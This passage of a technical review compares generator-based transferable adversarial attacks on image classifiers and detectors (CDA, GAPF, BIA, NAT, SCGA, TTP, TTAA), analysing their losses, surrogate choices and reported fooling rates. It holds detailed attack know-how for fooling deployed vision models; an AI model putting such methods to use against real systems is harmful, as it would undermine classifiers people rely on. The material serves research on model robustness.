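The generators beat noise, so something learned from an X-ray classifier carries over to photographs. But on ResNet-50, the generator trained on paintings changes the label on fewer than one image in three and leaves the classifier with 60.8% accuracy, compared with 70.7% under noise. When the training images are also X-rays, the gain over noise on ResNet-50 is four points. The paper's conclusion gives much higher figures for this setting, about 88% and 72%, but they are for a budget of 32. At that budget, noise alone changes VGG-19's label on 61.1% of images.

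Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) provide pretrained generators for four surrogate ImageNet classifiers in *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"*. Anyone who tests CDA with these generators is testing the easier setting.

### How much does the loss contribute?

The NeurIPS reviewers of *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* liked the results more than the idea. All three pointed out that the relativistic loss already existed. One called the paper "low in originality, but high in significance", and another objected that it didn't explain why the loss should help. The third noticed that the predictions on the adversarial examples were all "Jigsaw Puzzle" and wondered whether features in paintings are biased towards that class. Raising all the wrong classes equally at the start might favour a class that is easy to reach from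 any image, but plain cross-entropy could favour such a class too.

The gradient derivation, given in reply to these reviews, shows how the loss changes the training signal but doesn't explain why the result should transfer.

CDA's loss also can't have been responsible for its 19-point lead over GAP in the original comparison. Naseer and colleagues compared CDA's fooling rate of 99.8% with the 80.8% that Poursaeed and colleagues had published for GAP, both on VGG-16 with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. When Nakka and Salzmann retrained both methods as baselines for their own attack, GAP reached 99.9% and CDA 99.8%.

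On unseen classifiers, the retrained CDA kept a small lead over GAP. Each cell below gives the fooling rate of GAP, then of CDA, averaged over four unseen ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 10. Each column is a different set of training images. Nakka and Salzmann's averages for comics and paintings are higher because they include the surrogate.

| Surrogate | ImageNet | Comics | Paintings |
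|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5 / 58.5 | 59.3 / 58.0 | 48.0 / 62.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3 / 84.9 | 54.9 / 84.0 | 68.0 / 78.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 88.0 / 91.4 | 88.1 / 88.3 | 85.3 / 84.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1 / 81.3 | 89.1 / 79.9 | 73.2 / 73.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6 / 66.3 | 65.4 / 69.0 | 58.2 / 57.7 |
| Average | 73.5 / 76.5 | 71.3 / 75.8 | 66.5 / 71.3 |

With ImageNet training images, CDA beats GAP for every surrogate, by three points on average. With paintings, its lead comes entirely from VGG-16 and ResNet-152. With comics, CDA leads on average, but GAP would be slightly ahead without ResNet-152. The original test of the loss used ResNet-152 and paintings, where the retrained CDA leads by 10.9 points, slightly more than the gains first reported. The two sets of results broadly agree, but the original test happened to use a combination that suits the relativistic loss.

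The table only weakly supports the paper's explanation of cross-domain transfer. Naseer and colleagues attribute this transfer to the relativistic loss, which they say provides a "contrastive" signal that does not depend on the kind of image in the training set. But GAP, which has no such signal, loses only 2.2 points on average when trained on comics instead of ImageNet photographs, and 7.0 when trained on paintings. CDA loses 0.7 and 5.2, so most of the ability to learn from other kinds of image does not come from the relativistic loss.

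With ChexNet as the surrogate, where a signal of that sort ought to help most, GAP did better instead. It averaged 59.0% to CDA's 50.0% and led on all five training sets that Nakka and Salzmann tried. GAP also did slightly better against adversarially trained Inception models with a SqueezeNet surrogate and a budget of 16, raising their error by 27.2 points, compared with 25.6 for CDA. When trained on ImageNet, the two were almost level against object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, and cut the detectors' average precision from 62.7 to 14.5 and 14.4.

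None of these comparisons perfectly isolates the effect of the loss, because training details can change the fooling rate by more than a few points. For example, Nakka and Salzmann typically began training at a smaller budget when the surrogate was a ResNet or DenseNet. Their CDA generator, trained on paintings against ChexNet, fooled DenseNet-121 on 55.3% of images at a budget of 10. The original CDA paper reported 29.0% with the same surrogate, victim, training images and budget. This 26-point difference is far larger than CDA's average lead over GAP.

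## Why do GAPF and its successors attack the surrogate's middle layers?

GAP and CDA both compute their loss from the surrogate's final scores. Nakka and Salzmann blamed those scores for poor transfer, so they trained the generator to change the surrogate's activations partway through the network instead. They didn't name the method, and later papers variously call it GAPF, GAFP, LTP, LTAP or TDA.

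### The feature separation loss

Each layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of grids called channels, one for each of its filters. A channel records how strongly its filter responds at each position in the image. If $f_\ell(x)$ stands for all the activations at layer $\ell$, the feature separation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = \big\| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x^{adv}) \big\|_F^2$$

which squares the change in every activation and adds up the results. Training the generator raises this total.

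The attacker trains the generator as usual, except that the loss compares the surrogate's activations at a middle layer $\ell$ instead of its outputs. To compute the loss, the attacker passes the clean and perturbed images through the frozen surrogate only as far as $\ell$. This requires no labels, not even the surrogate's own predictions. The layers after $\ell$ aren't used in training, so the generator can't overfit to them, though it can still overfit to the layers up to $\ell$.

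The loss doesn't directly reward a wrong label, so the attack relies on the disturbance spreading through the later layers until the prediction changes. This nearly always happens on the surrogate. Nakka and Salzmann measured fooling rates of at least 99.3% on all five of their surrogates.

Because the loss is a squared distance, training pushes hardest on the activations that have already changed most. Suppose a layer has only three activations, with clean values of 2, 0 and 1 and perturbed values of 5, 1 and 1. The loss is 9 + 1 + 0 = 10, and its gradient on each perturbed activation is twice the change so far, which gives 6, 2 and 0. Nakka and Salzmann did notice that their perturbations changed a few filters' activations and suppressed the others or left them unchanged.

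### Why not an earlier or a later layer?

Nakka and Salzmann visualised filters from several networks by searching for the image that most strongly activates each one. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, those in the middle to textures, and those near the output to whole objects. The middle-layer textures looked much alike across networks, so a perturbation that disturbs a texture filter in the surrogate will probably disturb a similar filter in the victim.

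The early layers are also similar across networks, but disturbing them took a larger perturbation budget. The late layers are easy to disturb, but they depend too much on the particular network and its task, so attacking them works on the surrogate but transfers badly to other networks.

The best evidence for this comes from Nakka and Salzmann, who tested it directly by training generators against each block of layers in five surrogates, using 10,000 images from each of three training sets. For each surrogate, the same layer almost always did best, whatever the victim or the training set. In VGG-16 it was the eighth of the 13 convolutional layers. This makes the attack more practical, because an attacker can choose the layer by testing on any other classifier they have and expect the choice to suit the real victim. Nakka and Salzmann note that the chosen layer might not be optimal, and that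 a combination of layers might do better.

They also measured the similarity between the networks' layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers' responses to the same images and gives a score of up to 1. The table lists five layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-152, from earliest to latest, with each one's highest similarity to any of five DenseNet-121 layers. The layer that GAPF attacks is in bold.

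| Surrogate | Earliest | Second | Third | Fourth | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.71 | 0.58 | **0.75** | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.83 | **0.80** | 0.74 |

Nakka and Salzmann think these similarity scores also help explain the high transfer rates. But the attacked layer isn't the most similar one in either network, and ResNet-152's latest layer scores almost as high as VGG-16's attacked layer. Similarity may be necessary for transfer, but it can't explain why one layer is the best to attack.

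The case against attacking early layers is also inconclusive. Hashemi and colleagues, discussed earlier, improved the transfer of universal perturbations by adding a loss term for the surrogate's first layer, though they kept a loss on the output. Still, Wang and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that intermediate features carry more of the information that different architectures share.

### How well GAPF transfers

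Nakka and Salzmann tested GAPF on 5,000 ImageNet validation images at a budget of 10, using ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. Each figure below is the fooling rate in per cent, averaged over the four classifiers that did not serve as the surrogate. Each column is a different set of training images, and ChestX consists of chest X-rays.

| Surrogate | ImageNet | Comics | Paintings | ChestX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
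| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 89.7 | 45.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 93.2 | 78.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 50.6 |
| SqueezeNet | 83.0 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 61.2 |
| **GAPF average** | 86.8 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 56.7 |
| CDA average | 76.5 | 75.8 | 71.3 | 37.2 |
| GAP average | 73.5 | 71.3 | 66.5 | 37.8 |

With ImageNet training images, GAPF leads CDA by 10.3 points on average, whereas CDA led GAP by only three. GAPF has no such lead on the surrogates themselves, where all three attacks are close to 100%, so the gain is purely in transfer. (With ten gradient steps per image instead of a generator, the same loss averages only 41.8%.)

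The choice of surrogate matters even more than the choice of loss. GAPF's average ranges from 71.6% with VGG-16 to 94.9% with DenseNet-121, and its lead over CDA varies from 2.7 points with Inception-v3 to 16.7 with SqueezeNet. Results for individual surrogate-target pairs range from 46.6% (VGG-16 to Inception-v3) to 99.4% (DenseNet-121 to VGG-16).

Comics work slightly better than photographs as training images, though almost all of that advantage comes from VGG-16. Even a generator trained on X-rays changes more than half of the labels. GAPF usually leads, but with comics and an Inception-v3 surrogate it fooled ResNet-152 on 90.4% of images, compared with 97.3% for CDA.

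In a harder test, the surrogate was ChexNet, the pneumonia classifier from the CDA experiments. GAPF averaged 68.5% over five ImageNet victims and five sets of training images. It led GAP by 9.5 points and CDA by 18.5, though Nakka and Salzmann stress the larger lead. Its lead over GAP was 23.3 points when the generator, like ChexNet, was trained on X-rays, but only 2.7 with the full set of 80,000 paintings. These results fit the idea that middle layers hold textures all networks share, since attacking those layers should then help most when the training images look least like the victim's.

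The perturbations also work against object detectors. At a perturbation budget of 16, GAPF generators trained on ImageNet cut the average precision of four detectors from 62.7 to 9.3, compared with about 14.5 for GAP and CDA. When the training images were comics, GAPF cut it to 10.0, while the other two left it above 21. However, CDA did slightly better than GAPF when the surrogate was VGG-16 and the training set was ImageNet (9.7 against 10.2). Two of the detectors were built on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so some generators were attacking an architecture similar to their surrogate's.

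### New losses on the same layers, 2022 to 2024

GAPF's victims in the main experiments shared ImageNet's 1,000 classes with the surrogate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, assumed an attacker who has only ImageNet and doesn't know what task the victim performs. Their method, BIA, replaces the squared distance with the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed activations,

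$$\mathcal{L}_{BIA} = \frac{f_\ell(x) \cdot f_\ell(x^{adv})}{\|f_\ell(x)\|\,\|f_\ell(x^{adv})\|}$$

and trains the generator to lower it. Doubling every activation would raise GAPF's loss but leave this one unchanged, because the cosine depends only on the relative sizes of the activations.

BIA has two optional additions. One randomly normalises the training images, so that the generator trains on a wider range of image statistics than ImageNet's. The other applies weights to the surrogate's features so that the loss depends less on the surrogate's domain. Zhang and colleagues report average gains over earlier attacks of up to 7.71% on coarse tasks and 25.91% on fine-grained ones, such as distinguishing bird species.

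Aich, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, turned to images with several objects in them. Their surrogates list every object in a picture instead of giving one label. Their method, LPD-Attack, applies a squared-distance loss like GAPF's at four middle layers and adds a second loss that works on one location at a time. Let $q$ be the perturbed image's features at some location, $c_0$ the clean image's features at the same location, and $c_1, \dots, c_R$ the clean features at $R$ other locations. For each layer, the added loss is

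$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,c_0)}}{e^{s(q,c_0)} + \sum_{r=1}^{R} e^{s(q,c_r)}}$$

where $s$ is a scaled dot product that measures similarity. Raising this loss makes $q$ less like the clean features at its own location and more like those elsewhere. In a street scene, the features at a person's head might come to resemble those of a bicycle tyre. Plain feature separation only pushes the features away from their clean values, while this loss also gives them somewhere to go.

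The generators and their surrogates were trained on either Pascal VOC or MS-COCO, two multi-object datasets. On unseen victims trained on the same dataset, LPD-Attack beat GAPF by about one point with Pascal VOC and by only 0.1 with MS-COCO. The gain was much larger on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which were about 74% accurate on clean images. With Pascal VOC, GAPF lowered their accuracy to 69.9% and LPD-Attack lowered it to 45.1%. With MS-COCO, GAPF lowered it to 42.4% and LPD-Attack to 27.5%.

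Aich and colleagues conclude that GAPF's single hand-picked layer is very sensitive to the training data. Earlier results are hard to reconcile with this. GAPF changed the labels of 68.5% of ImageNet images with an X-ray classifier as its surrogate, and a classifier of everyday photographs should be a better surrogate. The best layer also stayed the same across comics, paintings and photographs, although the surrogates in that test were all trained on ImageNet. The poor result with Pascal VOC may therefore be partly due to baseline settings that didn't suit the new surrogates.

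Three later attacks kept BIA's cosine loss and added training signals. GAMA, also by Aich and others in 2022, guides the generator with both the surrogate and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Hunmin Yang and others published the other two, FACL and PDCL, in 2024. FACL treats spatial frequencies (coarse shapes and fine detail) differently when separating features. PDCL also uses CLIP, with text prompts.

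*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared all of these except LPD-Attack. Lower figures in the table mean a stronger attack. The fine-grained column shows the average accuracy of bird, car and aircraft classifiers. Detection is scored by average precision, and segmentation (labelling every pixel) by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

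| Attack | Year | Fine-grained | Detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 90.9 | 61.7 | 74.1 |
| CDA | 2019 | 69.9 | 29.5 | 22.9 |
| GAPF | 2021 | 49.9 | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| BIA | 2022 | 51.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| GAMA | 2022 | 48.6 | 24.4 | 24.8 |
| FACL | 2024 | 44.1 | 24.4 | 25.1 |
| PDCL | 2024 | 43.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 |

Attacking the surrogate's middle layers instead of its output lowered accuracy on fine-grained classification by 20 points, and new loss functions over the next three years lowered it by another six. BIA does no better than GAPF on these tasks, so its large reported gain probably comes from being compared with older attacks. On segmentation, CDA is still the strongest of the six attacks, even though its loss uses only the surrogate's class scores.

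### NAT: one generator per channel

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, measured how much an attack trained with GAPF's whole-layer loss changes each of the 512 channels in GAPF's usual VGG-16 layer. One channel changed a great deal and a handful changed moderately, but 424 hardly changed. They also synthesised the images that most activate the eight most affected channels, and all eight showed similar circular textures. GAPF's adversarial images contain the same circles, almost regardless of the input image.

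One possible explanation is that the gradient of the squared distance is larger for activations that have already moved further. It can't be the only one, because Nakka and Alahi saw the same uniform patterns with BIA's cosine loss. But changing a few channels can lower that loss too. In a layer with 512 equal activations, raising one without limit would bring the cosine down from 1 to about 0.04.

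NAT (Neuron Attack for Transferability) trains a separate generator for each channel $j$, which the paper calls a neuron, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_j = \big\| f_\ell^{\,j}(x) - f_\ell^{\,j}(x^{adv}) \big\|_2^2$$

Training 512 generators in full would take a lot of compute, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet's training images and ranked them by how well they fooled a DenseNet-121. They then trained the best 40 on the full set. The attacker tries these 40 in order of rank.

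The table gives average fooling rates in per cent on 41 ImageNet classifiers, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10. With ten tries, the attack on an image counts as successful if any of the ten perturbed versions changes the label.

| Victims | GAP | CDA | BIA | GAPF | NAT, one try | NAT, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 59.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 |
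| 7 transformer | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 15.5 | 25.0 | 44.9 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2 | 34.2 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 |

GAPF's lead over the older attacks disappears on transformers, where it does slightly worse than GAP. The textures that convolutional networks share seem to matter much less in transformers, which cut the image into patches. NAT improves the transformer average by 6.1 points over BIA, the best baseline, but a single attempt still fails on three images in four. On the standard ViT-B and ViT-L, NAT does slightly worse than BIA.

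The one-try column is the fair comparison, because the baselines are also scored on one try. There, NAT beats GAPF by 12.5 points on convolutional victims and 18.2 on the hybrids. The ten-try figures apply only when the attacker can submit several versions of an image and needs just one to work. An attacker allowed ten tries could also use GAPF generators trained on different surrogates, but the table doesn't include that baseline.

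Nakka and Alahi motivate NAT by asking whether an attack that disrupts more of the layer's channels would transfer better. Disrupting more channels can explain why ten tries beat one, but not NAT's gain with one try, since a single NAT generator targets a single channel. They observed that the patterns from GAPF and BIA resemble the one produced by attacking channel 241. Training with the whole-layer loss therefore also produced roughly one texture, so NAT's gain with one try must come largely from finding a better texture.

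Some of the gain may come from selection. NAT starts with 512 candidates and keeps those that transfer best to another classifier, while GAPF chooses among about five layers. That classifier, DenseNet-121, is also one of the 41 victims, although a single victim can't move the averages far. When Nakka and Alahi repeated the selection using VGG-16 itself, the averages fell by at most about two points. But that test allowed 40 tries per image, so the ranking hardly mattered, whereas with one try the result depends entirely on which generator is ranked first.

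VGG-16 was also GAPF's weakest surrogate. NAT's first generator fooled ResNet-152 on 89.1% of images and SqueezeNet on 89.5%. In the original experiments, GAPF fooled the same two victims on 98.7% and 95.6% of images with DenseNet-121 as its surrogate. An attacker who can choose the surrogate might gain more by replacing VGG-16 than by switching to NAT. Nakka and Alahi tested NAT with only one surrogate and one layer because testing more would have required training too many generators.

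The gain is smaller on the fine-grained tasks. With one try, NAT reduces the victims' average accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 44.1% for FACL, 50.1% for GAPF and 50.9% for BIA. The improvement over GAPF comes mostly from the SENet and SE-ResNet victims. GAPF is clearly stronger against a ResNet-50 trained to recognise birds, reducing its accuracy to 23.6%, compared with 36.5% for NAT.

### Steadying the generator's own features

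The attacks described so far all change what the loss measures in the surrogate. Jeong and colleagues instead examined the activations inside the generator. They grouped the standard generator's six residual blocks into early, middle and late pairs. The object's outline is still visible in the early blocks' activations but becomes blurred in the later ones.

To measure this, they split each block's activations into two clusters, foreground and background, and compared the result with a hand-drawn mask of the object. The overlap score for BIA's generator falls from 36.2 in the early blocks to 30.2 in the late ones. They define the generator's variability as the standard deviation of this score across the blocks, and argue that lower variability goes with better transfer.

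Their method, SCGA, can be added to any of the earlier attacks. It keeps a second copy of the generator, the teacher, whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the trained generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

Both copies receive the same clean image. An extra loss compares their activations $g_b$ and $g'_b$ in the two early blocks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cons} = \sum_{b=1}^{2} w_b\, \max\big(0,\ \tau - \cos(g_b,\, g'_b)\big)$$

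Here $w_b$ is a learned weight for each block. The penalty is zero once the cosine similarity exceeds the threshold $\tau$, so the two copies need to match only roughly. The total loss is the original attack's loss plus 0.7 times this penalty. After training, the attacker discards the trained generator and uses the teacher, so an attack takes no longer than the original.

The loss only keeps the early features close to their own recent average, and it contains no information about where the object is. Jeong and colleagues argue that averaging removes noise from these features and leaves the object's coarse shape, which guides the later blocks to put the perturbation on and around the object.

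The next table shows the effect of adding SCGA to each attack. The first numeric column gives the average percentage-point gain in fooling rate over 21 ImageNet victims. The other columns give the values before and after adding SCGA.

| Attack | Gain in fooling rate | Fine-grained accuracy | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | +7.49 | 69.9 → 54.8 | 2.77 → 1.51 |
| GAPF | +7.65 | 49.9 → 40.8 | 2.59 → 2.98 |
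| BIA | +1.28 | 51.1 → 47.1 | 2.82 → 2.06 |
| GAMA | +1.28 | 48.6 → 46.1 | 2.46 → 1.41 |
| FACL | +1.20 | 44.1 → 41.8 | 2.19 → 1.17 |
| PDCL | +0.11 | 43.9 → 43.1 | 2.08 → 0.71 |

The two oldest attacks, CDA and GAPF, gain the most from adding SCGA. CDA's fooling rate rises on convolutional victims but hardly changes on transformers. GAPF also improves on each of the six transformers, by between two and nine points. With SCGA added, GAPF's 2021 loss becomes the strongest of the six attacks on fine-grained tasks, ahead of both 2024 attacks with the same addition.

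The three attacks that gain just over one point start from moderate fooling rates. BIA's, for example, rises from 49.38% to 50.66%. PDCL gains a negligible 0.11 points, and Jeong and colleagues suggest that its CLIP-based loss may obscure the finer structure that SCGA preserves.

Retraining can also change fooling rates by much more than these small gains. Against DenseNet-121 with a VGG-16 surrogate, GAP's fooling rate was 58.9% when Nakka and Salzmann trained it and 80.9% when Nakka and Alahi did.

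The variability column also counts against the proposed explanation. GAPF has the largest gain in fooling rate even though its variability rises, while PDCL ends with the lowest variability and its fooling rate barely improves. Jeong and colleagues also offer an explanation based on spatial frequencies, in which SCGA strengthens the coarse structure in the generator's features. But in GAPF's late blocks the share of low frequencies falls from 0.95 to 0.75, which Jeong and colleagues interpret as a useful return of fine detail. This second explanation doesn't predict much, because it treats both a rise and a fall in low frequencies as helpful.

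Their ablation, which starts from BIA, shows which parts of SCGA matter. The fooling rate is again the average over the ImageNet victims.

| Version | Fooling rate | Fine-grained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BIA alone | 49.38 | 51.07 |
| Averaged teacher, no extra loss | 44.08 | 48.46 |
| Teacher and extra loss on early blocks | 50.66 | 47.10 |
| Teacher and extra loss on middle blocks | 48.71 | 50.95 |
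| Teacher and extra loss on late blocks | 48.75 | 49.03 |

Jeong and colleagues write that each component improves performance, but this holds only on fine-grained tasks, where averaging the weights accounts for most of the gain. On ImageNet victims, averaging alone weakens the attack by more than five points, and adding the extra loss on the early blocks recovers little more than that. Applying the same loss to the middle or late blocks instead leaves the attack weaker than plain BIA on ImageNet victims.

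## How does TTP make an unseen model answer with a chosen class?

GAPF trains its generator to push the surrogate's activations away from their clean values, but not toward any particular class. A targeted attack must make the model predict a chosen class, and this transfers to unseen models much less easily than just causing a wrong prediction.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared how well untargeted and targeted examples transfer between networks. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five convolutional networks all classified correctly, and ran a per-image search against each network in turn. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples always produced the chosen label on the network used to make them, but did so at most 4% of the time on the others.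 Weak perturbations don't explain this low rate, because a typical colour value changed by about 23, more than a budget of 16 would allow.

Liu and colleagues took one photograph and mapped how each network labelled the images around it, on a plane spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The region where the label stayed correct had nearly the same boundary in every network, so a perturbation that moved the image out of that region in one network would usually do so in the others. But no network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 classes anywhere on the plane, so no perturbation within it could reach most target classes.

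They then searched for examples that fooled four networks at once, which raised the targeted success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%, with larger perturbations. On a plane through one of these examples, the target class occupied similar regions in the four attacked networks. In the fifth, its region had almost the same centre but was much smaller. An attack that stops just inside the surrogate's boundary could therefore miss the victim's region, so it has to get close to the middle.

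### Aiming at photographs instead of a label

Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), the 2021 method of Naseer and colleagues, uses real photographs of the target class to train the generator. If the target is "fire truck", the generator is trained to perturb a cat image so that the surrogate responds to it as it does to a photograph of a fire truck.

The measure of similarity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of class probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is

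$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

This is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. It changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, so TTP adds both directions. In each training step, the attacker draws a batch of $N$ source images and a batch of $N$ target-class photographs, and pairs them at random. With $p^i$ for the surrogate's probabilities on the $i$-th perturbed image and $q^i$ for those on its partner, the loss is

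$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ D_{KL}(p^i\,\|\,q^i) + D_{KL}(q^i\,\|\,p^i) \Big]$$

and training lowers it. Here is an example with three classes and two possible perturbed versions of a cat.

| | Fire truck | School bus | Tabby cat | Cross-entropy | $D_{KL}(p\|q)$ | $D_{KL}(q\|p)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire truck ($q$) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | | | | |
| Version A ($p$) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 1.11 |
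| Version B ($p$) | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Cross-entropy with the label "fire truck" depends only on the 0.60, so it is the same for both versions. The KL loss is twice as large for version A, mostly because A still has a 30% probability of being a cat, 30 times that of the real fire truck. Version B's remaining probability goes to "school bus", which is also the surrogate's second most likely class for a real fire truck. Minimizing the KL loss therefore trains the generator to remove what is left of the cat as well as to add features of a fire truck.

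Because the pairs are random, the loss for any given source image is lowest at one fixed compromise between the outputs for all the target photographs. This term alone would pull every perturbed image towards a typical fire truck, without reproducing the variety among real ones, so Naseer and colleagues are being generous when they describe it as matching the distribution of perturbed images to that of the target class.

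Naseer and colleagues also present TTP as independent of the surrogate's class boundaries. This claim fits better when the surrogate was trained without labels, because TTP then compares general features. With an ordinary ImageNet surrogate, it compares scores for 1,000 classes. In their tests with MoCo, a network trained without labels, TTP still beat GAP and CDA, which used labelled surrogates. Even with such a surrogate, the attacker has to know which photographs show the target class.

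### Augmented copies and neighbours

TTP copies each source batch and randomly rotates, crops, flips, recolours or greys the copied images. The generator perturbs these copies too, within the same budget, and a second loss $\mathcal{L}^{aug}$ applies the two-way KL divergence to them. TTP leaves the target photographs unchanged. Naseer and colleagues argue that different networks transform the same features differently from layer to layer, so a pattern that works despite rotation and cropping is more likely to work on an unfamiliar network.

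A third loss compares relationships within a batch. For the target photographs, the attacker computes the cosine similarity between the surrogate's outputs for every pair. For the source images, the similarity is between each perturbed image and each perturbed augmented copy:

$$S^{t}_{ij} = \cos\big(f(x^t_i),\, f(x^t_j)\big), \qquad S^{s}_{ij} = \cos\big(f(x^{adv}_i),\, f(\tilde{x}^{adv}_j)\big)$$

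A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and $\mathcal{L}^{sim}$ is the two-way KL divergence between the two tables. Suppose that in a batch of three images, a real photograph of a fire truck has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.6 to each of the other two. The softmax gives 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. A perturbed image with a similarity of 0.7 to its own augmented copy and 0.3 to each of the other two gives the same row, because the softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. The term therefore encourages a perturbed image to resemble its own augmented copy more than the others, by about the margin found among real photographs.

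The full loss is the plain sum $\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}^{aug} + \mathcal{L}^{sim}$. TTP's blur before the projection is a three-pixel Gaussian filter.

### The ten-target test

Each TTP generator is trained to target one class. Naseer and colleagues trained each generator for 20 passes through 50,000 random ImageNet images, using 1,300 photographs of the target class. Their ten target classes were great grey owl, goose, French bulldog, hippopotamus, cannon, fire engine, Model T, parachute, snowmobile and street sign.

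The test has two versions. The larger one perturbs all 49,950 ImageNet validation images outside the target class. The smaller one, which allows comparison with older attacks, perturbs only the 450 validation images from the other nine target classes. The score in both is the success rate averaged over the ten targets.

With VGG-19 with batch normalisation (layers that rescale the activations) as the surrogate, TTP succeeded on 47.07% of images against ResNet-50 in the smaller test, compared with 17.09% for CDA and 5.4% for the best per-image attack. In the larger test, TTP's success rate against a wide ResNet-50, which has more channels per layer, was 32.63%, about four times CDA's rate and 16 times that of the best per-image attack.

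TTP's results look best when VGG-19 is the surrogate. The next table gives success rates in per cent from the larger test at a budget of 16, averaged over four unseen convolutional victim models.

| Attack | VGG-19 surrogate | DenseNet-121 surrogate | ResNet-50 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (per image) | 1.9 | 7.1 | 12.4 |
| GAP | 11.4 | 40.2 | 64.2 |
| CDA | 11.6 | 46.8 | 69.4 |
| TTP | 37.9 | 60.4 | 79.7 |
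| TTP, trained on paintings | 36.5 | 59.6 | 77.5 |

TTP's success rate is 26 points higher than CDA's when the surrogate is VGG-19, but only ten points higher when it is ResNet-50. Switching the surrogate from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 raises CDA's success rate by 58 points, far more than switching from CDA to TTP does on any surrogate. Using paintings as the source images lowers TTP's success rate very little, though the target photographs still come from ImageNet.

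The ten targets don't seem to favour TTP. When Naseer and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 test with 100 targets spread across ImageNet's classes, TTP averaged 74.3% and CDA 55.7%, so the lead grew to almost 19 points. Success varies a lot between targets. Against VGG-16, the ResNet-50 generators succeeded on 94.9% of images when the target was a hippopotamus and 56.7% when it was a great grey owl. The attack's success rate is only 0.56% against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 1.

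### Within and across families

Naseer and colleagues conclude that the success of a targeted attack depends more on how much the surrogate and victim differ than on how strong the victim is, for per-image attacks as well as for generators. Their generators trained on ResNet-152 transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is the weaker classifier. Transfer from small networks to large ones also got worse as the difference in size grew.

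Architecture has a similar effect. DenseNet-121 generators succeed on 68.7% of images against ResNet-50, which also has shortcut connections, but on only 58.9% against VGG-19, which has none. However, ResNet-50 generators do slightly better against DenseNet-121 (81.6%) than against ResNet-152 (80.6%), even though ResNet-152 is in the same family as ResNet-50.

Training the generator against several networks from one family improves transfer. With four VGG surrogates instead of one, TTP's success rate against ResNet-50 rose from 45.9% to 71.7%. This may be because the generator has to include more of the features that could make an unseen network choose the target class. In unclipped outputs for the target "snowmobile", a generator trained against DenseNet-121 produced mostly the vehicle's blades, while one trained against DenseNet-169 produced the pine trees in the background.

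### What each part of TTP contributes

Naseer and colleagues tested TTP's components against a difficult victim, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in artistic styles, which makes a classifier rely less on texture. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. With the first KL loss alone, TTP succeeded more than twice as often as GAP and CDA. Blurring raised the success rate, the augmented copies raised it by another large amount, and the neighbourhood term raised it further. After one pass through the training images, the full method beat GAP and CDA generators trained for 20 passes.

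The benefit of augmentation varies widely between target classes. On average, it raised the success rate from 17.8% to 30.3% against the VGG-16 trained on repainted images and from 63.5% to 78.8% against an ordinary VGG-16. Against the ordinary model, the rate for hippopotamus rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while the rates for great grey owl and parachute hardly changed. Against the model trained on repainted images, the rates for those two classes fell slightly, contrary to Naseer and colleagues' claim that augmentation helps every class.

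### TTAA adds a discriminator that learns

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples*, keep TTP's first KL loss but argue that class probabilities alone describe the target class poorly. Their method, TTAA, adds a comparison at a middle layer of the surrogate. Like GAPF, it uses a middle layer because different networks respond more similarly there.

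The comparison uses a second small network, the feature discriminator $D$, with four convolutional layers. It receives the surrogate's middle-layer activations for an image and estimates the probability that they came from a real photograph of the target class. Unlike the surrogate, it learns during training, so TTAA has a true GAN discriminator, as AdvGAN does, but one that inspects activations instead of pixels. With $r$ for the activations, the generator minimises

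$$\mathcal{L}_{label} - \sum_i \log D(r^{adv}_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{label}$ is the two-way KL loss, while the discriminator learns to give real photographs a score near 1 and perturbed images a score near 0.

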